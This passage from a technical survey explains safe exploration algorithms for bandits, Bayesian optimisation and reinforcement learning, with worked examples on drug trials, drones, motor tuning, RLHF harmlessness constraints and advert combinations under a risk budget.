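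In the last experiment, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one metre. Berkenkamp and colleagues included the drone's speed in the Gaussian process, so that results at one speed also gave information about similar speeds. Starting from data at 1 metre per second, they repeatedly chose the highest speed at which they could use the model to certify some settings as safe. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, but above that speed it could not stay close enough to the circle. The best settings at high speed were less aggressive than those at low speed, so reusing the low-speed controller would have been unsafe.

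### Separating expansion from optimisation

SafeOpt's choice of the most uncertain action combines expanding the certified set with finding the best action in it. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, does these one after the other. It plays expanders until their costs are known to within ε, then searches the resulting set for the highest reward. This makes each stage simpler, but the first stage may expand the set in directions where rewards are low. Like SafeOpt, StageOpt can miss the best action if unsafe actions separate it from the seeds.

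SGP-UCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, also has two stages but is designed for low regret. It extends their earlier algorithm Safe-LUCB, which has a random opening phase, from linear costs to Gaussian processes. SGP-UCB needs no slope limit, but the user must supply a set of seeds for the opening phase.

The opening phase has length T′ of order β²σ²/(λ₋ε²), where λ₋ measures how much a random seed reveals about the least explored feature of the cost function, and ε is a safety margin. Regret is measured only against actions whose cost is at least ε below the limit, which avoids the problem of an optimum exactly on the limit. The total regret of SGP-UCB is at most of order T′ + β√(γT). Amani and colleagues describe this as the first sublinear regret bound for the problem.

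Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one covers safe actions beyond an unsafe stretch, because the seeds must be varied enough to determine the whole cost function. A linear cost in d dimensions requires d suitable seeds, and a quadratic cost in two dimensions requires six. For the smooth kernel used above, the number grows as (d + log(T/ε))^d. Ignoring constants, that is about 160 seeds for the paper's simulations, which had only 100 actions in total.

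In those 500-round simulations, the best algorithm depended on the number of seeds. With many seeds, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, because the regions those two could reach did not contain the best action. SGP-UCB did poorly with few seeds, and StageOpt did well by comparison with an intermediate number. A version of SGP-UCB without the opening phase had almost linear regret in every case, which is the same failure of plain optimism as in the linear problem.

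### Choosing the most informative action

Uncertainty about an action's own cost is only an indirect measure of what a trial would reveal about other actions. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measure this directly. If p is the model's probability that an untried action z is unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

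If an action z is safe with probability p, the uncertainty about its safety, measured as entropy in nats, is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.06 when p is 0.01. For each action x already certified as safe, ISE-BO calculates two values: how much a trial of x would reduce this uncertainty on average, for the z where the reduction is greatest, and how much the trial would reveal about the highest safe reward. It plays the action for which the larger of the two values is highest.

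ISE-BO requires no slope limit and works directly in continuous sets, whereas SafeOpt's definition of expanders requires a finite list of actions. But ISE-BO must search over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions in the optimisation.

Bottero and colleagues tested ISE-BO on 50 random problems with two-dimensional actions, where it performed about as well as SafeOpt. Its advantage was clearer when one half of the action set was noisier than the other. In these tests, which used four and six dimensions, ISE-BO used trials more efficiently because it took the noise level into account. SafeOpt-style methods sampled both halves about equally often because they choose trials based only on the model's uncertainty, not on how much a noisy trial would reduce it.

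### More dimensions

Smooth kernels become less useful as the number of dimensions grows, because few actions are close to a tried one in every dimension. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, model the cost as a sum of functions that each depend on only one or a few dimensions. In the simplest case, the kernel is

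k(x, x′) = k₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + k_d(x_d, x_d′).

A trial then gives information about every action that shares a value with the one tried, however different their other values are. As with two drugs in a linear model, the algorithm can certify combinations it has not tried, as long as the model includes any important interactions.

Their method, SafeCtrlBO, also replaces SafeOpt's slow search for expanders by playing the most uncertain action near the edge of the certified set. In their motor experiment, this reduced the computing time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds. This rule expands the set as intended only under an extra geometric condition, so they treat it as a heuristic when that condition does not hold.

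The experiment tuned six gains of an electric motor in five runs of 100 trials each. SafeCtrlBO raised the best performance score from 11.7 to 28.8, compared with 23.7 for a version of StageOpt and 21.4 for a version of SafeOpt. It recorded 39 threshold violations over the 500 trials. Most involved soft limits on performance, such as response speed, and Wang and colleagues report no violations of the hard limit that protected the motor from excessive current.

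The result is limited evidence for additive models, because the kernel in this experiment included interactions among all six gains and so did not assume that the cost was a sum of simple parts. Even for the simplest additive kernel, the number of expansion trials that the paper gives as sufficient is a product over the dimensions. If each gain needed five test values, that number would be 15,625 for six gains.

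### Noise with occasional large errors

Most of these methods assume that large measurement errors are very rare. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) drops this assumption, since radar measurements and network delays can include occasional extreme values. Its algorithm requires only that the user can sample from the noise distribution, for example with a simulator. It takes many samples in each round and uses the largest as a bound on the noise. It then runs a version of SafeOpt with confidence intervals based on these bounds.

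For a single measured quantity, the number of samples m in round t has to satisfy

(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²),

where ν is the permitted chance that the noise exceeds its bound in one round, and κ is the probability that the samples fail to provide such a bound in some round. With ν = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this requires about 350 samples in the first round and 1,260 in the hundredth. The samples are cheap because they come from the simulator and not from the real system.

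This generality makes the confidence intervals wider. The formula for β adds up the noise bounds from all rounds as if every error could be as large as its bound, so the errors do not average out. Even if the algorithm repeats one action many times, the action's estimated cost still has a margin of about one noise bound. Tokmak and colleagues' method may therefore be unable to certify actions close to the limit when large errors are common.

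### Barrier steps for learning from human feedback

A Gaussian process over all the parameters of a language model would be impractical. A barrier method avoids modelling the whole safe region by improving one current setting in small steps, each short enough to stay safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) applies this idea to training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An action here is a setting of the model's trainable parameters, and it is safe if the model's average score for harmlessness stays above one or more minimum levels.

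Let g_i be the safety gap for the i-th requirement, that is, the harmlessness score minus its minimum. The method maximises

helpfulness + η(log g_1 + … + log g_m).

The logarithm falls without limit as a gap g_i approaches zero, so the term pushes the model away from the boundary with a force proportional to η/g_i, where the constant η sets the strength.

The force alone does not guarantee safety, because a long step could still cross the boundary. The method therefore limits the length of each step to

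g / (√(Mg) + 2v)

for every requirement. Here g is a lower confidence bound on the gap, v is an upper bound on how fast the gap changes in the chosen direction, and M limits how quickly that rate can change. A step of length s reduces the gap by at most vs + Ms²/2, which for this length is never more than g/2. No gap can therefore lose more than half its value in one step. With M = 1 and v = 0.5, the longest step is about 0.076 when the gap is 0.1, but only 0.009 when the gap is 0.01. As in the example with the slope limit, steps become shorter near the boundary.

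Repeated halving could still bring the gap close to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if, near the boundary, there is always a direction that increases all the small gaps at once, then with high probability every gap stays above a fixed multiple of η throughout training. The method also needs a starting model that is known to be safe.

The guarantee also covers models used only to gather information. To find a good direction, the method makes random changes to the parameters, and evaluators compare the resulting answers with the current model's. These changes are small enough that the altered models are safe too. To estimate the gaps, the method uses evaluators' judgments of whether individual answers are acceptable.

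Chen and colleagues compared the barrier method with a primal–dual method, which adjusts the penalty for harmful answers in response to violations. In a small artificial problem with 18 parameters, the primal–dual method produced unsafe settings 66.6 per cent of the time with low noise and 68.9 per cent with high noise. The barrier method produced none at either noise level, but its final reward was further from the optimum.

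They also trained eight parameters added to the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The estimated safety gap was negative in 43.5 per cent of the primal–dual method's settings and in none of the barrier method's. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal–dual method raised it to 2.94. Breaking the limit accounts for some of that difference, but the primal–dual method's safe settings still averaged 2.86.

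The experiment used simulated evaluators, and the method needed about half a million of their judgements for each of up to 300 updates. Human evaluators could not provide feedback on that scale, so a practical version would have to use far fewer judgements or rely on an automated evaluator. The limit applies to average harmlessness, so a model can meet it and still give some harmful answers.

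## Action sets with gaps, isolated actions or awkward shapes

Many safe algorithms explore by taking small steps away from a safe action or by scaling an uncertain action back towards one. Neither works if a drug comes only in fixed doses, or if a car must either wait at an intersection or accelerate hard. If the cost is linear, an algorithm can sometimes still certify an action across such a gap as safe, depending on what it can learn about the cost from the actions it can already play.

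### A finite set with a missing direction

In the two-drug trial, the limit is 0.5 and the algorithm is given an upper bound of 1 on the length of the cost vector. Suppose the true cost vector is (0.6, 0.2), the reward vector is (0.8, 0.9), and the drugs come only in fixed doses.

| Treatment | Highest possible cost before any data | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
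| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

If only (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.5) are available, the algorithm has to start with (0.3, 0). It learns about drug 1 from the results, but nothing about drug 2. Even if it knows that the first entry of the cost vector is exactly 0.6, the second could be as high as 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The cost of (0.3, 0.5) could then be 0.18 + 0.4 = 0.58, so the algorithm can never certify the better treatment.

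A better algorithm would not help, for the same reason as with unrelated arms. The treatment (0.3, 0) produces the same results whether the cost vector is (0.6, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.8), so an algorithm cannot use it to rule out the second case, in which (0.3, 0.5) is unsafe. A safe algorithm therefore loses 0.45 in reward with nearly every patient. If the doses were adjustable, the algorithm could give the first patient 85 per cent of (0.3, 0.5), which is safe without any data, and start learning about drug 2 immediately.

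Adding the treatment (0, 0.3) also solves the problem. It is safe from the start and reveals the toxicity of drug 2. After n patients on each of the single-drug treatments, with λ = 1 and exact estimates, the upper bound on the cost of (0.3, 0.5) is

0.28 + β√(0.34 / (1 + 0.09n)).

With β = 2, this falls to the limit after 302 patients on each treatment. The width of the gap does not matter here, since neither single-drug treatment is close to (0.3, 0.5). The algorithm needs safe actions that together cover every direction in which the new action differs from zero. It may also have to alternate between them deliberately, because ROFUL's guarantee relies on scaled-down actions that this set does not contain.

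### Sharp corners and the T^(2/3) bound

The shape of a set can slow learning even when the set has no gaps. Suppose an action x has several results that matter for safety, such as the power flows on several lines of a grid. The expected results are Θx, where Θ is an unknown matrix, and they must stay inside a known safe region. The algorithm can predict these results only to within some margin, so it must keep its predictions at least that far from the region's boundary. In a narrow corner, this means staying far from the tip.

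Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, measure this effect. Let D be the set of results that are both achievable and safe, and let D_Δ contain the points of D around which a ball of radius Δ fits inside D. The sharpness of D is the greatest distance from any point of D to the nearest point of D_Δ:

**Sharp(Δ) = max_{x in D} min_{y in D_Δ} ‖x − y‖.**

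A disc has a sharpness of Δ and a square about 1.4Δ, because the square's corners are further from its shrunken version. In two dimensions, a corner with angle φ is Δ/sin(φ/2) away from the shrunken set. This distance is 3.9Δ for an angle of 30 degrees and 11.5Δ for 10 degrees.

Like Safe-LUCB, their algorithm starts with T′ rounds of random safe actions, which reduce the margin to order 1/√T′. If the sharpness is at most a constant times Δ, the loss per round from staying away from the corner shrinks at the same rate, and the regret is of order T^(2/3), the same as for Safe-LUCB when the safety gap is zero. To choose T′, the user needs a lower bound on the radius of the largest ball that fits inside D.

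The sharpness is small enough for this result if every point of D belongs to a polytope (a flat-sided solid such as a cube) that has positive volume and lies inside D. Every closed, bounded convex set with positive volume qualifies, as do some sets with gaps, such as two separate squares. If the known safe actions lie in one square but vary in every direction, their results determine Θ, and the algorithm can then certify actions in the other square.

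Star-convexity neither implies the polytope condition nor follows from it. The L-shaped set of doses for two drugs that cannot be combined is star-convex, but it has no area and fails the polytope condition. Two separate squares meet the polytope condition but are not star-convex.

If D has an isolated point or a thin line sticking out of it, no ball fits there, however small Δ is. The sharpness then stays above a fixed value, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T. This bound can be too pessimistic. For example, the treatment (0.3, 0.5) is an isolated point, but its cost is far enough below the limit that the algorithm can certify it with data on both drugs.

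A cusp, where two curves meet at an angle of zero, also fails the polytope condition. If the curves are y = x² and y = −x², the tip is about √Δ away from the shrunken set. With this distance and a matching choice of T′, the paper's general regret bound is of order T^(4/5), which is larger than T^(2/3) but still sublinear.

### Simulations with three octahedra

Hutchinson and colleagues tested the algorithm on three safe regions shaped like octahedra, two of them stretched along one axis. The reward was the position along that axis, so it was always highest at the tip. They did six runs for each region, each with 1,000 rounds, including an opening phase of 100. The values below follow from the dimensions in the paper.

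| Distance from centre to tip | Best reward | Radius of largest ball that fits | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 1.7Δ |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 3.0Δ |
| 30 | 30 | 6.9 | 4.4Δ |

After the opening phase, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper attributes the difference in regret between the regions to their sharpness, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. Stretching the region also triples the best reward, so regret per round can be larger, and it slightly changes the largest ball that fits inside the region.

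Regret can sometimes grow as √T rather than T^(2/3) even with sharp corners. In the paper that introduced ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues extend the algorithm to problems with a linear reward and several uncertain results that must stay in a convex region. They prove regret of order √T if a ball of radius r around zero fits inside the region. In the proof, moving the results a fraction s of the way towards zero guarantees room around them for a ball of radius sr, so the algorithm gives up only a small fraction of the reward when the margin is small. The regret bound is proportional to 1/r and does not depend on the angles of the corners.

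### Safe-PE for a finite number of directions

A trial may offer a small number k of drugs or fixed drug mixtures, each at an adjustable dose. The action set then consists of k line segments that start at zero, one for each drug or mixture. Safe-PE (safe phased elimination), also by Hutchinson and colleagues, uses this shape to discard whole directions. It works in phases that double in length, starting with a single round.

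1. In every round, it considers the largest certified action in each remaining direction and plays the one with the widest margin, whatever its estimated reward.
2. It estimates the reward and cost vectors from the data of this phase alone.
3. It removes directions whose estimated reward is too low.
4. It recalculates the largest certified action in each direction that remains.

The elimination rule has to allow for directions that look poor only because the algorithm cannot yet go far along them. Let v be the current action in some direction, and let x̂ be the certified action with the highest lower bound on reward. Safe-PE keeps the direction if

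θ̂·x̂ − θ̂·v ≤ w(x̂) + w(v) + (2S/b)w(v),

where w is the margin and S is a known upper limit on the lengths of both θ and the cost vector. An ordinary elimination rule would have only the terms w(x̂) and w(v).

In the earlier example where plain optimism got stuck, drug 1 is well studied and has a reward of 0.8. Drug 2 is better at a full dose, but the algorithm can certify only half a dose, with an estimated reward of 0.45 and a margin of 0.25. The difference in estimated reward is 0.35, so the ordinary rule would discard the best drug. With S = 1.25 and b = 0.5, the extra term adds 1.25 to the right-hand side, so Safe-PE keeps drug 2.

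Ignoring logarithms, Safe-PE has regret of order √(dT)/b², compared with d√T/b for ROFUL. Its regret grows more slowly with d because its confidence bounds are narrower. If the noise is independent between rounds, Safe-PE can use simpler bounds, because the choice of actions within a phase does not depend on the new noise. One bound per direction also covers every dose in that direction. With ten directions in ten dimensions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the noise term in β is about 4.4 times the spread of the noise for Safe-PE and 12.3 times for ROFUL.

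This advantage disappears when the number of directions, k, is very large, because the bounds also grow with the logarithm of k. If the directions are all 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube, the regret bound returns to order d√T.

Safe-PE also had clearly higher regret than ROFUL when Hutchinson and colleagues simulated both on ten separate directions in ten dimensions, with b = 0.5 and S = 2. They ran only three trials, but they note that elimination methods often lose to upper-confidence-bound methods despite better bounds. Safe-PE ignores reward when it chooses among the remaining directions, and it discards the data from earlier phases when it computes new estimates. Its regret bound also has larger constants. With the simulation's values of b and S, the full bound for Safe-PE over 100,000 rounds is more than 100 times ROFUL's.

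### Two separate driving modes

Roknilamouki and colleagues study the car at the intersection as a reinforcement learning problem rather than a bandit problem. The algorithm learns over many episodes of H steps each, and the expected cost must stay within the limit b at every step. Cost is linear in d features of the action and the state, which is the car's current situation.

They replace star-convexity with what they call the Local Point Assumption. It has two parts, which must hold in every state:

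- **Room around the seed action.** All feature vectors within a distance ε of the seed action's features are available (within the flat surface that contains all feature vectors in their model).
- **Room near the limit.** If an action's cost is between b − ι and b, the algorithm can scale the action back towards the seed action at least until its cost falls to b − ι.

Away from the seed action and the limit, the set can have any shape, including gaps. The assumption is not strictly weaker than star-convexity, since the L-shaped set of doses contains no points near zero in most directions.

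Reinforcement learning makes gaps harder to handle because the algorithm must estimate the value of a state, the total reward it can expect from there. Suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and larger actions are better. If the largest action the algorithm can certify is 2/3, a tiny increase in the estimated cost lowers that maximum to 1/3, and the estimated value of the state drops sharply.

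The standard proof requires a finite list of value functions that includes a close match for every function the algorithm might compute. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that, in a one-dimensional example with this gap, the list must be at least as long as the number of states. If there are infinitely many states, no finite list exists and the proof fails. Bandit algorithms don't estimate the value of future states, so they don't have this problem.

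Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, therefore starts with an opening phase of random actions at distance ε from the seed action. These are safe, and they make the cost estimates precise enough that small changes no longer remove large parts of the certified set. When ι is small, the required number of episodes is

K′ = (2d/ε²)(16β²/ι² − λ).

After that, the regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, as in the star-convex case. The gap makes the opening phase longer, and it can be extremely long. With six features, ε = ι = 0.1, λ = 1 and β = 3, the formula gives about 17 million episodes. The user also needs to know ε and ι, or lower bounds on them, to set the length.

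In the driving simulation, a pre-trained collision-avoidance module blocked a range of intermediate speeds at the start of each episode, so the algorithm did not have to discover the gap. The algorithm learned only how to stay in its lane, and it never left the lane in the reported runs. It could move from slow driving to hard acceleration because it modelled the car's position in the lane as linear in the features, so data from slow driving also provided information about fast driving.

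### Randomising between actions

An algorithm can also deal with gaps by choosing a probability for each action instead of choosing a single action. If it plays each action x_i with probability p_i, the average action is the sum of the p_i x_i, and these averages fill the space between the original actions. The set of probability distributions is convex even if the original set is a short list of unrelated arms.

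Pacchiano and colleagues use this idea in the version of their problem that limits only the average cost over the algorithm's random choice. The strict version rules out trying unrelated arms, but with the average limit, the algorithm can try an unknown arm with a small enough probability. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the safe arm costs 0.1 and no arm can cost more than 1.0. Playing an unknown arm with probability 0.4 gives an average cost of at most

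0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The policy meets the requirement, but if the unknown arm's true cost is 1.0, about 40 per cent of patients receive a treatment with twice the permitted cost.

This exposure may not end when the algorithm has learned the costs. In the three-drug trial with a limit of 0.3, drug B had a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1, and drug C had a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.6. Giving C to 40 per cent of patients and B to the rest results in an average cost of exactly 0.3 and an average reward of 0.64, compared with 0.6 if everyone gets B. The best policy under the average limit therefore keeps giving the unsafe drug to some patients indefinitely.

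For K unrelated arms, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm OPB finds the best probabilities in each round by solving a linear program, which is a standard and efficient computation. If the safe arm has reward r₀ and cost c₀, the regret is of order

((1 − r₀)/(b − c₀)) · √(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. Their version for general sets of feature vectors, OPLB, has no efficient implementation in general.

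An average limit therefore suits app notifications better than medical treatment. It also does not create intermediate actions. A car that chooses at random between waiting and accelerating never drives at the average of the two speeds, so both actions still have to be safe.

### When safe play reveals too little

Gaps and isolated actions are a problem when the algorithm loses reward by staying safe and learns little in return. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) turns this trade-off into a general measure of difficulty. The paper's setting is not a bandit problem, because the algorithm sees the loss of every action after each round. However, it gets noisy feedback about the safety constraint only for the action it plays.

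Their method first asks an ordinary learning algorithm to recommend an action, or probabilities over several actions, from the possibly safe set. It then replaces the recommendation with one from the certified set. For a constant κ > 0, the difficulty of a round is

**V_κ = (extra loss from the replacement) − κ × (uncertainty about the cost of the action played).**

The extra loss is the largest that the replacement could cause in that round. The uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest costs consistent with the data for the action played. If V_κ is at most zero, the algorithm learns enough to justify the reward it gives up. Total regret is at most the sum of V_κ over all rounds, the ordinary algorithm's regret, and κ times a term that measures how quickly the uncertainty can fall. For linear costs, that last term is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms.

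Sridharan and Yoo also give a lower bound. If the average of V_κ stays large as the number of rounds grows, no safe algorithm can make its average regret per round tend to zero.

In the fixed-dose trial, for example, suppose that the rewards and the toxicity of drug 1 are known and that the ordinary algorithm recommends (0.3, 0.5). If the only certified treatment is (0.3, 0), each replacement loses 0.45, and that loss is known exactly. V_κ is therefore 0.45 in every round, whatever κ is.

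If (0, 0.3) is also available, replacing (0.3, 0.5) with it loses 0.42. The algorithm can certify (0.3, 0.5) once the data show that the toxicity of drug 2 is at most 0.64. Until then, the data allow both the true value of 0.2 and values above 0.64, so the uncertainty about the toxicity of (0, 0.3) is at least 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.132. With κ = 3.2, V_κ is never positive, so the algorithm keeps learning until it can use the better treatment.

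This no longer works if the true toxicity of drug 2 is exactly 0.64, which puts the cost of (0.3, 0.5) on the limit. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but the algorithm still cannot certify the treatment and loses 0.42 each time. With adjustable doses, it could give a fraction of (0.3, 0.5) that approaches the full dose as the uncertainty falls. The loss would then shrink with the uncertainty, and a fixed κ would be enough. Sridharan and Yoo use this kind of scaling to obtain regret of order √T for linear constraints and linear losses. The best earlier bound they know of was of order T^(2/3).

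## Choosing combinations of items under a risk budget

A social media influencer who is unsure about a list of adverts cannot post half of each one, so there is no scaled-down version of the list to try. The influencer can, however, post some of the adverts today and the rest tomorrow. Hou and colleagues build a safe algorithm on this idea. Their model has L items, each action combines at most K of them, and every item played gives a separate result between 0 and 1. If v_i is the variance of item i's results, a combination S is safe if

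Σ v_i < b, summed over the items i in S,

where b is the risk budget. The failure probability δ covers the whole run.

### Removing, adding and replacing items

Suppose that the budget is 0.4 and that four adverts have true variances of 0.20 (A), 0.06 (B), 0.04 (C) and 0.24 (D).

| Change to {A, B, C} | Result | Total risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {A, B, C} | 0.30 | Yes |
| Remove A | {B, C} | 0.10 | Yes |
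| Add D | {A, B, C, D} | 0.54 | No |
| Replace B with D | {A, C, D} | 0.48 | No |
| Replace A with D | {B, C, D} | 0.34 | Yes |

Variances are never negative, so removing an item cannot raise the total variance, and every subset of a safe combination is also safe. The same holds for any risk that adds up over items and is never negative, such as an expected cost. Adding an item raises the total by that item's variance. Replacing item i with item j changes the total by v_j − v_i, which can push it over the limit.

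A result between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. An algorithm can therefore safely add an untried advert to any combination whose upper bound on risk is below b − 0.25, which is 0.15 here. If the limit applied to the riskiest single item instead of the total, one untried item could be enough to break it. Hou and colleagues think safe exploration is infeasible in that case without further assumptions.

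Results for individual items can also be used to estimate the value of combinations that have not been tried. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an example in which a policy that plays {1, 2} half the time and {2, 3} the other half provides enough data to estimate the value of {1, 3}.

All of this depends on defining risk as the sum of the items' variances, because the variance of the total reward would behave differently if the items were correlated. If two adverts each had a variance of 0.2 and one did well exactly when the other did badly, their total could have zero variance, and removing one advert would raise it to 0.2. If they always did well together, the variance of their total would be 0.8, twice the sum.

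Variance is also a poor measure of the harm in Hou and colleagues' example, where some adverts expose viewers to fraud. An advert that 1 per cent of viewers click has a variance of about 0.01 whether those clicks are harmless or lead to fraud. Hou and colleagues note that their method works with other measures of risk if suitable confidence bounds exist. For fraud, a separately recorded measure of each advert's harm would be more natural.

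### Splitting a combination compared with scaling an action down

In a continuous action set, an algorithm such as ROFUL picks a promising action that may be unsafe, then plays the largest fraction of that action it can certify as safe. A combination of items can also be reduced, but only to one of a limited number of subsets.

| | Continuous set | Combinations of items |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller version of an uncertain action | A fraction of it | Some of its items |
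| Smallest possible change | As small as necessary | One item, which can change the risk by up to 0.25 |
| Loss from a small excess in the upper bound | Small | At least the reward of one item |
| Best action exactly on the limit | Regret of order √T is still possible | The algorithm can never certify it |

Suppose an action's risk has an upper bound of 0.43 and the limit is 0.4. If the action is a dose and its risk is linear in the dose, the algorithm can give 93 per cent of it and lose 7 per cent of the reward. If the action is a list of three adverts, the algorithm has to leave out at least one. Showing the list in two parts takes two rounds to earn what the full list would earn in one.

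The loss for combinations therefore stays at one item or more until the upper bound falls within the limit and then disappears, rather than shrinking gradually as the estimates improve. This is why Hou and colleagues assume that no combination has a risk exactly equal to the limit. They also show that if risks may lie arbitrarily close to the limit, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

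Hou and colleagues point out that earlier methods with a safety requirement in every round, including those of Khezeli and Bitar and of Moradipari and colleagues, explore by trying actions close to ones already known to be safe. This does not work for combinations of items, because even the nearest combination of the same size differs by a whole item.

### Confidence bounds for items

Hou and colleagues' algorithm is PASCombUCB (Probably Anytime-Safe Combinatorial UCB). It computes bounds for each item and adds them up to get bounds for combinations. After n observations of an item, the margin on its mean reward is

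r(n, ω) = (1 + √ε) · √( ((1 + ε) / 2n) · ln( ln((1 + ε)n) / ω ) ),

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, and a smaller ω makes failure less likely. The bound holds for every n at once, so the algorithm can check it after each round.

The margin on the variance is 3r, three times the margin on the average. The variance equals the average of the squared results minus the square of the average. The average of the squares has an error of at most r. For results between 0 and 1, an error of r in the average changes its square by at most 2r, so the two errors add up to at most 3r.

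The algorithm sets ω to δ/T² for the upper bound on variance, which it uses to certify combinations, and to 1/T² for the lower bound on variance and for the reward. A smaller δ therefore makes the algorithm slower to certify a combination but does not widen the bounds it uses to rule one out.

These margins shrink slowly. With a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the margin on the upper variance bound is about 0.10 after 18,000 observations of an item and 0.05 after 72,000. The algorithm caps the upper bound at 0.25, the largest possible variance. An item with an observed variance of 0.01 therefore keeps an upper bound of 0.25 for roughly its first 3,100 observations.

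### How PASCombUCB chooses and splits combinations

The algorithm starts with combinations that are safe regardless of the data. A combination of q items has a risk of at most 0.25q, so it is sure to stay within the budget b if q is at most b/0.25. With b = 0.4, that allows one item at a time. If b is below 0.25, even a single untried item may exceed the budget, and the algorithm has no safe way to start without more information about the items.

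1. PASCombUCB plays combinations of at most q items until it has two observations of each item, the fewest from which it can estimate a variance.
2. It computes upper and lower bounds on the mean and variance of each item, and adds them up for each combination.
3. From the possibly safe set (the combinations whose lower bound on risk is below b), it selects the combination A with the highest upper bound on reward.
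4. It splits A into parts. It takes the items in order and adds each one to the current part if the part's upper bound on risk stays within b. Otherwise, it starts a new part with that item.
5. It plays each part in a separate round, then returns to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one phase. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and the selected combination contains adverts A, B and C, with upper bounds on variance of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08. A and B total 0.35, so they fit together. Adding C would bring the total to 0.43, so C forms a part of its own. The algorithm posts A and B in one round and C in the next. If later data lower the bound for A to 0.21, the total falls to 0.39 and the algorithm can post all three together.

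As long as the confidence bounds hold, every part is safe and the best safe combination stays in the possibly safe set. Splitting also prevents the algorithm from getting stuck, as it can with plain optimism, because it gets one new observation of every item in the selected combination in each phase.

The greedy split does not always use the fewest rounds. It splits bounds of 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, in that order, into two parts of 0.40 each, but it makes three parts if the order is 0.15, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25. However, any two consecutive parts have a combined bound above b, because otherwise the second part's first item would have fitted into the first part. The greedy split therefore always takes less than twice the minimum number of rounds.

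PASCombUCB relies on two further conditions. One is that it can solve the optimisation in step 3. When every combination of up to K items is available, this is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem is easy to solve for ten items but can be slow to solve for large collections.

The other condition is that every subset of a permitted combination is also permitted. This is true of a list of adverts but not of a route through a road network, because half a route does not reach the destination. Hou and colleagues mention choosing waypoints for a self-driving car as a case where safety matters at every moment, but their algorithm could not split such a route.

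### Regret from poor choices and from safety checks

If the algorithm splits combination A into n parts, the phase takes n rounds and earns μ_A in expectation, the expected reward of A. The best safe combination would have earned μ* in each of those rounds. The regret of the phase is therefore

nμ* − μ_A = (μ* − μ_A) + (n − 1)μ*.

Hou and colleagues attribute the term μ* − μ_A to suboptimality, since A may be worse than the best safe combination. The term (n − 1)μ* is the regret from checking safety, and it is zero once the algorithm can play all of A at once.

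Suppose that adverts A, B and C have expected rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, and that together they form the best safe combination. Showing all three in each of two rounds would earn an expected 2.5. Splitting them into two parts and showing one part per round earns 1.25. The algorithm has chosen the right adverts, so the whole loss of 1.25 comes from the safety check.

How long these losses continue depends on what the algorithm has to learn from the data. Let g be the distance between a combination's risk and the limit, and Δ the amount by which its reward falls short of μ*. The table leaves out constants and factors of K.

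| Selected combination | Splitting it stops when the data show that | Observations needed per item |
|---|---|---|
| The best safe one | It is safe | log(T/δ) / g² |
| Safe, with a lower reward | It is worse, or it is safe | The smaller of log T / Δ² and log(T/δ) / g² |
| Unsafe, with a higher reward | It is unsafe | log T / g² |
| Unsafe, with a lower reward | It is worse, or it is unsafe | The smaller of log T / Δ² and log T / g² |

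The algorithm saves time by not determining the safety of every combination. Once there is enough data to establish that a combination has a lower reward than the best safe one, the algorithm stops selecting it, whether or not it is safe. If an unsafe combination has a higher reward than the best safe one, the algorithm can rule it out only after establishing that its risk exceeds the limit.

### How close the bounds are

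If g now stands for the smallest distance between any combination's risk and the limit, Hou and colleagues prove that the regret of PASCombUCB over a long run is at most of order

√(KLT log T) + (LK²/g²) log(1/δ).

They also prove that, when K³ ≤ L², there are problems in which the regret of any safe algorithm is at least of order

√(KLT) + (L/g²) log(1/δ),

as long as the second term is smaller than T. With 50 adverts and 5 posted at a time, for example, K³ is 125 and L² is 2,500, so the condition holds.

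The first term in each bound is what an algorithm would lose without a risk budget, and these terms differ only by a factor of √(log T). The second term is the extra loss from staying within the budget. For a fixed δ, this extra loss does not grow with T, so it matters less in longer runs, but it is inversely proportional to g², so halving the distance to the limit quadruples it.

The safety terms in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of K², which is 25 in the example with 50 adverts. One factor of K comes from the loss assigned to each extra round, which is the whole reward μ* in the upper bound but only about μ*/K, roughly the reward of one item, in the lower bound. The lower bound uses this smaller loss because an algorithm might be able to play all but one of the items in a combination while it is still checking the full set.

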